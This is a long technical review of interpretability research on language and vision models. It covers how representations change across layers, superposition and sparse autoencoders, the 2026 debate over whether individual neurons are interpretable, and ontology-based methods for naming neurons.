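The best-known progression across layers in language models runs from grammar to meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained small classifiers to recover information from BERT's layers and recorded which layers the classifiers relied on most. They relied on early layers for parts of speech and on progressively later ones for sentence structure, the names of people and places, who did what to whom, and which words refer to the same person or thing.

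This matches the order in which older language software performed the same tasks, but the order is only an average. Tenney's group found that in individual sentences, BERT could complete a task that usually comes later and then use the result to revise an earlier one. A fixed order would sometimes be a handicap because, for example, a pronoun's meaning can help to settle the grammar of a sentence.

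BERT is also small and old by current standards, and work on newer models suggests that the most useful information is not always at the top. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested representations from different depths on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping them by subject. Middle layers often did better than the last one. The last layer has to produce the next token, and information about a text's subject may be less useful for that than information about which word fits.

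### First-layer neurons that respond to context

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found that hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. If layers progressed from words to grammar to meaning, the first layer should not contain such neurons.

One of them, neuron 704, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The words that push its input furthest in one direction include "colour", "Labour", "BBC", "London" and "whilst", and those that push it furthest in the other include "color", "mom", "Texas" and "toward". Gibson's analysis keeps the current word fixed as "the", which is the same in both kinds of English, so the difference has to come from the words before it.

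Attention makes this possible in a single layer. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. Many heads concentrate on a few tokens. Gibson identified six in the first layer that spread their attention widely and pay little regard to what the tokens are. Together, they supply the first layer's neurons with something close to a summary of the recent text. For neuron $j$, the combined input from these heads is approximately

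$$\sum_{i} p_i \, c_j(t_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is the weight of that position, which falls slowly with distance, and $c_j(t)$ is how much token $t$ contributes to neuron $j$. Suppose ten recent tokens each have a weight of 0.1, "colour" contributes 3, "London" contributes 2 and the other eight contribute nothing. The total is 0.5. If "color" and "Texas" appear instead, contributing −3 and −2, the total is −0.5.

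Gibson could calculate the contributions from the model's weights, without searching a large collection of texts for examples that activate each neuron. The calculation needed only one sample text, to set the scale of the attention weights. A neuron counted as context-sensitive if its twentieth-largest contribution, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold. Some of the neurons selected this way had not been active on the sample text.

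The method approximates the attention weights, and it studies only one current word at one position, halfway through the longest text the model can process. Gibson named the properties by looking at lists of words. The list for neuron 704 includes "Dublin" and the euro sign, although Ireland is not in the Commonwealth, so the name is only approximate.

These neurons are an exception to the ladder if "complex" means abstract or dependent on a large part of the input, but not if it means "requiring many steps to compute", which is how St-Yves and colleagues measured complexity. A weighted count of British and American words is a simple calculation, even though people describe what it detects with an abstract phrase.

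### The depths at which a model can name its concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines which layers of Anthropic's Claude models contain concepts that the models could put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the distinction behind the term: people can describe a plan they are making, but not the processing that turns lines on a screen into words.

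An earlier tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, which converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This works only if the stream uses the same code in the middle as at the end, and in early layers it gives unreadable results. Gurnee and colleagues correct for changes along the way with a tool they call the Jacobian lens:

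1. Calculate how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ would alter the final stream, both at that token and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 texts. The average is a grid of numbers, $J_l$.
3. For a new text, multiply the stream at layer $l$ by $J_l$ and apply the model's final step.

The lens produces a ranked list of words that the contents of the stream tend to make the model output, now or later. Averaging removes effects that depend on one text. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through copying the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of "crookedly".

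Across many texts, the readouts became meaningful about 38% of the way through the model and remained so until about 92%. In earlier layers, they were noisy and mostly unreadable. In the meaningful range, a concept often persisted across consecutive tokens, while in later layers the lens increasingly showed the next token. These boundaries are approximate because the researchers used 25 evenly spaced layers, and the transition was more gradual in some models.

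The lens may find no readable words in the first third because the stream contains no concepts there that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to detect them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a test that does not rely on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", completed them with a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The processing does change at that depth, but a sharp switch between two countries does not show that the model could name them there.

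A concept can also affect the model's output without appearing in the lens. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top readouts. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared as the model processed the same passage. The model used the property both times but represented its name only when the question required it.

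This removes an apparent conflict with Gibson's neurons, because a first-layer neuron can distinguish British from American English without the stream containing anything that would lead the model to output "British". It also limits what the lens can show about the ladder, since the lens finds where the model can name a concept, which may be only some of the places where the model represents it. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the readable concepts never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the stream.

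### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

The Jacobian lens allows for a code that changes from layer to layer. If the change were large, the same output vector could mean "dog" in layer 10 and something unrelated in layer 20, and anyone naming neurons would need a separate dictionary for each layer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

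The test relies on the fact that a neuron's output vector never changes. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains, a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron $i$ belongs to layer 20, its normal contribution enters the stream there:

$$x_{20} = x_{19} + a_i v_i + \text{everything else the layer adds}$$

To move the output, the experimenter leaves $a_i v_i$ out of layer 20 and adds it to the stream at another layer, such as 12 or 26. The vector's effect should stay about the same if the layers share a code, and change if its meaning depends on its layer. Shone and Dunlap conclude that neurons write in an "approximately fixed basis", in which the same direction in the stream stands for roughly the same thing at most depths. Their other two findings concern how rarely one neuron adds two unrelated concepts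 and how facts are spread over many neurons.

Skip connections guarantee part of this result. A vector added at layer 12 is still in the stream at layer 20 unless the layers in between remove it, so moving an output to an earlier layer should often have a similar effect. But the architecture does not guarantee that the layers in between will respond to the vector as later layers do. Moving an output to a later layer is a different test because fewer layers remain to act on it. If the output keeps its meaning, the layers it skipped were not essential for interpreting it.

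Shone and Dunlap's finding fits the reordering experiments, because middle layers could hardly tolerate a change of order if each used its own code. It is harder to reconcile with the failure of the logit lens in early layers, where the code seems to differ from the one at the end. Both results can hold because the finding is approximate and covers only most layers. Individual output vectors may also have a more stable meaning than the stream as a whole, which contains much else.

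A fixed output code is evidence against the idea that each layer translates its input into a new, higher-level vocabulary, but later neurons may still respond to more complex things. For example, a neuron in layer 8 might add "dog" when the current word is "poodle", while one in layer 20 adds "dog" after a paragraph about an animal that barks and fetches sticks. Both neurons have the same output, but the second responds to something that takes much more processing to detect. Labelling neurons only by their outputs would give both the same name and hide this difference.

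### What still has to come later

In a convolutional network, receptive fields grow with depth, which guarantees some order among the layers. Transformers lack this guarantee. In an image transformer, one attention step can connect opposite corners of the picture, and in GPT-2, it can connect the current word with one from hundreds of words earlier. Any order among a transformer's layers must therefore come from training or from the calculation itself.

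Part of the order does come from the calculation, because a layer can only use results that earlier layers have produced. To work out 3² − 2 by squaring first, the model has to compute 9 before it can subtract 2, which is why "nine" appeared before "seven" in the lens. This would also explain why performance fell most on mathematical problems when Sun and colleagues changed the order of Llama2's layers. The same applies to images, if a network recognises a car by first finding its wheels and windows.

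In this sense, complexity still rises with depth in transformers, because results that depend on a longer chain of other results have to come later. The rise is clearest in the first part of the network and ends before the last layers, which prepare the output. But the length of the chain poorly predicts how abstract a concept seems to people. For example, GPT-2 can detect British English in its first layer, while Claude takes many layers to arrive at the number seven.

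## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and the 2026 dispute about them

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces and also to the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues described it in *Zoom In*, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Neurons like this are hard to label from a knowledge graph. Neither "cat" nor "car" is correct for this one, and an ordinary knowledge graph has no item that covers those two things and little else.

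For several years, most researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more features than neurons and so stores them in overlapping directions, which makes unrelated features share a neuron. If so, nobody can read a layer neuron by neuron without first untangling its features. In 2026, several groups reported that the neurons of current language models are much easier to read than superposition predicts, and a researcher who had co-written *Zoom In* argued that its famous examples never showed superposition.

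### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, studies the hypothesis in networks small enough to work out by hand. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, most of them zero at any one time. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

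Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Each entry of $W^{\top}W$ is the overlap between a pair of directions, and $b$ is a constant that the network adds to each output. Ideally, different features would not overlap, but a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other.

With five features and two dimensions, training can settle on a regular pentagon, with the five directions 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When only feature 1 is present, $W^{\top}Wx$ is

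$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

The ReLU removes the negative numbers, which leaves two false traces of 0.31. The network can remove those as well by making the directions slightly longer and $b$ negative. With a length of about 1.2, every overlap grows by a factor of 1.45, so the traces become 0.45 and the true feature 1.45. Setting $b$ to −0.45 then gives exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Two numbers have stored five features without error, as long as the features appear one at a time and at full strength. (A feature at half strength comes out at about 0.28.)

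The same calculation can go badly wrong when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both present, it gives (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0). The result contains neither of them, only feature 2, which lies between them and was absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an everyday example in which "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

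Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then when one is present, the chance that at least one of the other four is also present is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 4%. If each is present in half of all inputs, that chance is 94%. The alternative is to keep two features and drop the other three, which loses a dropped feature every time it appears. A 4% risk of confusion is clearly better than that, but a 94% risk may well not be.

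Most features of the world are rare in this sense. Few photographs contain a wheel, and few sentences are about Colorado. Real layers also have far more than two dimensions, which reduces the interference because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.03. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's team got a network with 30 neurons to represent 400 features.

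The first of the two stored numbers in the pentagon is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Anyone who tried to name that number by what changes it would find that all five features do. The grouping would also be arbitrary, because the network would work just as well with the features in any other order around the pentagon. If cat faces and car fronts share a neuron for this reason, we can learn nothing from the pairing about how the network represents cats or cars.

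Counting polysemantic neurons can't establish that a network uses superposition, though. In the rotation example with wheels and grass, both neurons responded to both things, even though two neurons were enough to store the two features separately. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's explanation, from his glossary, that superposition in neurons makes them polysemantic but polysemantic neurons can exist without it.

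### Untangling a layer with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to get the five features back from the two numbers. It is a second network, which turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$ and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}f + b_{pre}$$

In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

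The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$, and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting its weight.

The second term separates overlapping features. In the pentagon with directions of length 1, features 2 and 5 together, at a strength of 1.62 each, produce the same point as feature 1 alone, because their sideways parts cancel. The penalty is $3.24\lambda$ for the pair and $\lambda$ for feature 1, so training favours feature 1, which is correct if features rarely coincide. When features 1 and 3 do appear together, they produce the same point as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62, and the penalty wrongly favours feature 2.

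In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) used this method on a small one-layer transformer. It said it abandoned neurons because the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported that the method also worked on a far larger model, and sparse autoencoders became the field's main tool.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of these autoencoders. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret. One feature may split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may absorb some of the cases that a general one should cover. Studying how a network changes during training also takes extra computation, because the autoencoder has to be updated as the network changes.

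The method also assumes that a feature is a direction, that a stronger feature is a longer vector in that direction, and that two features together are the sum of their vectors. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports counterexamples in common language models. One trained vector, added to a model's activations at four different strengths, steered it towards four different tasks. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so these experiments don't show how often a model's own features break the rule. If a vector's effect can change with its length, a neuron's output might also mean one thing at an activation of 2 and another at 10.

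### The low scores of 2023

The case against neurons also rested on two attempts to score their interpretability. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that automatically generated descriptions of neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

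Both figures appear in an essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now thinks they reflect the models and tools of 2023 more than neurons themselves. Anthropic's model was unusual in having a single layer, so its neurons had no earlier MLP to build on. OpenAI's figure depended on the quality of the automatic descriptions, since even a neuron with a clear function fails if the program misdescribes it.

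### Circuits made of neurons

The first of the 2026 challenges came in January, when Arora and colleagues questioned how earlier work had compared neurons with autoencoder features. An MLP's output is a list of numbers, and earlier work had treated those numbers as the "neurons". But each number is a sum of contributions from every neuron in the layer, so Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead.

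Their main test was a grammar task. Given a beginning such as "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has", and the score $m$ is how much it prefers the correct verb. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the score, kept the most important ones as a circuit $C$, and fixed all the others at their average activation. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

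where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything fixed and 4.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, fixes the circuit and leaves the rest active. It should be close to 0, because a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that can do the job.

Switching from MLP outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders, and around 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The group also studied two-step questions, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

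Arora's group suggests that the difference arises because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The MLP's output has no such preferred axes. Network Dissection's rotation experiment had already suggested that features in AlexNet tend to line up with neurons.

However, the neurons in a small circuit may not be nameable, and a neuron in one small circuit may also belong to many unrelated ones. The result removes one argument for autoencoders, that explanations in terms of neurons would be too long to be useful, but it doesn't establish what share of neurons have a clear meaning.

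### A second look at the cat and the car

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed an answer to that question in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that spread widely. It begins with the examples from *Zoom In*. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), re-examination showed that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both contain. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, which is simpler than the images that activate it most strongly had suggested.

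*Zoom In* had a second famous example, in which the car detector feeds into several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and Cammarata had thought the network stored the car signal among the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The two never saw another circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

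The most telling evidence comes from retraining. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding ordinary architectural improvements of the kind later designers used to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features together, a network with no more neurons should have had the same problem.

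Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, rather than mixing more unrelated things as superposition predicts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This matters for matching layers to a classification, because the breadth of a neuron's category can depend on the size of the network as well as on the layer.

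Like most of the earlier descriptions of InceptionV1, these are judgements about images by someone with a hypothesis to defend. Results from an older network, AlexNet, are also less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of what the network does and were easier for people to interpret. These components are carefully chosen mixtures of neurons, whereas the rotation experiment had shown only that neurons do better than random mixtures.

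Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparently unrelated responses to a neuron's history. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy". During training, it came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Without that history, the trained neuron's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated.

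### Two poles for each neuron

The word "pole" matters for reading the 90%. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The first sum works as a gate. When it is 4, SiLU gives 3.93 and the gate is open. When it is −4, SiLU gives only −0.07 and the gate is nearly closed. When the gate is open, the second sum decides the sign of the activation. With a first sum of 4, a second sum of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, so the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream. A second sum of −2 gives about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts that vector.

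Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately, as two poles. A neuron that responds to one thing at its positive pole and something quite different at its negative pole counts as two successes, though the older method would count it as polysemantic. If 90% of poles responded to one thing and the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles, and many of those would respond to a different thing at each. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on the stream, but it makes the 90% hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023.

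In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each layer's MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for every token. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. Because the loss is an average, it could still hide a large effect on some rare kind of text, as overall accuracy hid the damage from removing the bed neuron.

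To determine how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues identified the earlier neurons that caused each strong activation and the later ones that used it. They grouped activations that involved the same circuit and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron that responded to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

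Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a judge model that had only the description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a description as loose as "places in the western United States" would probably do well for the Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention any such place. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in several scores, which let overly broad labels pass.

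The second test is harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description alone. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. A description that was much too broad would lead the model to predict strong activations in the wrong places, so less of the damage would be reversed. The 73% covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best. In the third test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

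### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most of this evidence still starts from what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap looked mainly at what neurons add to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to turn the output vectors into words. They found that neurons write in a roughly fixed code, which is relevant to the order of a transformer's layers.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model's output toward "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. Anyone looking only at the texts would see computer security and the Bible and call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases.

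Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that add one concept at a time, even if they add unrelated concepts on different occasions. It therefore doesn't contradict the older observation that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. It does suggest that later layers seldom receive two unrelated concepts from one neuron at once, which is the kind of confusion that the pentagon produces.

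They also examined how a model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons that each have a meaning and can be interpreted individually. A model can also store more facts than it has neurons without superposition if it stores each fact as a combination of neurons. For example, 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs.

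In a second article, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are a useful check on the neurons' names, because a name that helps someone pick the right neuron for a job must be at least partly correct.

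Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, for four reasons. The first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The second is that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, and they all write to the same stream of 4,096 numbers. The third is that correcting the interference would probably use more resources than superposition saved. The fourth is empirical, since a method that breaks an MLP's weights into components found fewer active components than there were neurons. Linsefors presents this expectation as a current belief. If correct, it would explain how researchers could find superposition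 in the stream but not in the neurons of the same model.

### Replies from outside Goodfire

Some researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both commented before Tigges's group published its measurements, but Hilton's point still holds, because knowing what most neurons respond to is far from knowing how a model uses them together.

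A reply with new data appeared in late November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study measured how many neurons the model has to keep per token before its loss rises by more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose about twentyfold. The other families of ordinary models, without separate experts, showed the same pattern to different degrees:

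| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

All of these shares are higher than the 7.8% that Tigges's group kept, partly because the group's model has a "shared expert", which processes every token and which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the share kept under the group's rule was about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered it to 12%.

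The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. It sends each expert only some of the tokens, so an expert's neurons receive fewer kinds of input. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

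The numbers in the table and Arora's 200 neurons measure different things, so they don't conflict. Around 200 neurons explain why Llama rates "have" as more likely than "has" in one kind of sentence. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for its whole prediction at an ordinary token, including everything it gets right about grammar, subject and style. Even if 90% of those had a clear name, a full account of one token would include some 257,000 names. Most neurons may still have one main job, but that alone does little to make a large model readable.

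*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* attacks the evidence from another side. Its author, testingthewaters (2026), points out that ordinary text is where explanations matter least. People want to interpret models in order to foresee unexpected behaviour, so an explanation should tell them more than they could learn by reading the prompt. The essay proposes testing neuron descriptions on several harder kinds of text:

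- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words and nonsense
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- attempts to get round a model's safeguards

The essay contains no such tests, so it gives no reason to think the descriptions would fail them. But there is a precedent for failure in BERT, where Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one collection of text to another.

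### One neuron, several counts

How many jobs a neuron is found to have depends on counting decisions that the published percentages don't show. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents list every condition that seemed to activate a neuron, split the list into its smallest parts and cluster the parts by meaning. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. These are all strong activations, so weak ones can't explain the difference from Goodfire's "one main job". The studies used different models, but they also counted differently. Liu's agents keep every plausible condition and treat each cluster as a separate meaning, while Cammarata counts related offshoots as part of one job.

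One of Cammarata's examples shows how much the decisions matter. A neuron in a language model responds to the *Titanic*. Its weak activations include other voyages and steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activations occur where the next word is "boat". With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Text so far | Activation | Word the neuron makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A passage about the *Titanic* | 10 | boat |
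| "Noah built an enormous wooden" | 6 | boat |
| A passage about another sea voyage | 3 | boat |
| A passage about steam engines | 2 | boat |

If we ignore activations below 8, the neuron responds to one thing, the *Titanic*. Lowering the cut-off to 5 adds a Bible story and makes the neuron look polysemantic. At a cut-off of 1, it responds to four things, or two if the three related to ships and steam count as one. Judged by its output, it has a single function at any cut-off. Cammarata accepts much of this and treats the 90% figure as a rough estimate that depends on the threshold. Looking only at strong activations, in smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

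The name a neuron gets from a knowledge graph depends on the cut-off and on whether the name describes the neuron's input or its output. "Titanic" is an item in many knowledge graphs, linked to its shipping line and its route. "Makes the word *boat* more likely" describes the neuron's effect on a sentence, and it covers boats that have nothing else in common. The John neuron is even harder to name, because a knowledge graph has separate items for the password program and the Gospel writer, with no reason to link them, and in the model they share only a word.

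## Naming trained neurons with an ontology

Network Dissection took its names for neurons from a flat list of 1,197 concepts, in which "bed" is no closer to "chair" than to "waterfall". Pascal Hitzler, Abhilekha Dalal and others at Kansas State University instead choose names from an ontology and test each name on new photographs. Their studies directly test whether a knowledge graph can name single neurons.

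### What an ontology adds to a list of labels

Suppose a neuron responds to beds, chairs and sofas. A program that names neurons from a flat list of concepts has to pick one of the three or join them with OR, as Mu and Andreas did. With an ontology that classes all three as furniture, the program can use the shorter name "furniture". If that name is right, wardrobes should activate the neuron too, even if none of the example images contained one.

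Description logic is the family of formal languages in which people write ontologies. Four of its operators are enough here:

| Operator | Example | Images that fit |
|---|---|---|
| has some (∃) | ∃contains.Bed | those with at least one bed |
| and (⊓) | ∃contains.Bed ⊓ ∃contains.Lamp | those with a bed and a lamp |
| or (⊔) | ∃contains.(Bed ⊔ Sofa) | those with a bed or a sofa |
| not (¬) | ¬∃contains.Bed | those without a bed |

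In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) read the expression ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed) as an image with a table and a bed. Strictly, because the brackets enclose both concepts, it describes an image containing a single object that is both a table and a bed. Their later labels, such as "footboard and chain", need the same loose reading.

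### Searching for an expression that separates two sets of images

Concept induction starts with a set $P$ of positive examples, a set $N$ of negative examples and a knowledge base $K$, which here holds the ontology and the images' annotations. It looks for an expression $E$ that fits every positive example and no negative one. Usually no expression does this perfectly, so the program ranks the candidates by coverage, the share of examples they sort correctly:

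$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies", so $K \models E(p)$ says that image $p$ provably fits the expression.

For a small case, take a hierarchy of four classes: furniture, bed, chair and lamp. Beds and chairs are furniture, and lamps are not. Three images activate a neuron strongly and three weakly:

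| Image | Activation | Annotated objects | Chair and lamp? | Furniture and lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong | bed, lamp | no | yes |
| 2 | strong | chair, lamp | yes | yes |
| 3 | strong | chair, lamp | yes | yes |
| 4 | weak | chair | no | no |
| 5 | weak | bed | no | no |
| 6 | weak | lamp | no | no |

"Chair and lamp" fits two of the strong images and correctly excludes all three weak ones, so its coverage is (2 + 3)/6, or about 0.83. "Furniture and lamp" also fits image 1 and scores (3 + 3)/6 = 1. The program inferred "furniture" from the hierarchy, since nobody had annotated any of the images with it.

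Coverage is much less informative when the two sets differ greatly in size. With 3 strong images and 97 weak ones, an expression that fits no image would score 97/100 = 0.97. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same fault when plain accuracy is used to score neuron labels.

### Making the search fast enough

An older program, DL-Learner, builds expressions step by step and calls a reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, to test each one. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) reports that a single run on annotated scene photographs could easily take over two hours, and the work required thousands of runs. Their program, ECII, calls the reasoner once, records which objects belong to which classes, and then tests candidate expressions by comparing sets.

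ECII is faster than DL-Learner but can be less accurate. With an ontology of 7,300 statements, DL-Learner found perfect expressions in an average of 983 seconds, while ECII took 21 seconds and reached an accuracy of 0.67. With 12,193 statements, DL-Learner had found nothing better after 75 minutes than "contains something", which scored 0.375, while ECII reached 0.94 in 51 seconds.

By default, ECII also discards every class found among both the positive and the negative examples. In the small case above, that would remove all four classes, since each appears in at least one strong and one weak image. This setting favours classes too rare to appear in the negative set. If Dalal and colleagues left it on, that would help explain why their program gave neurons names such as "rocking horse and rocker" and "toothbrush and pipage".

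### From a neuron to a tested label

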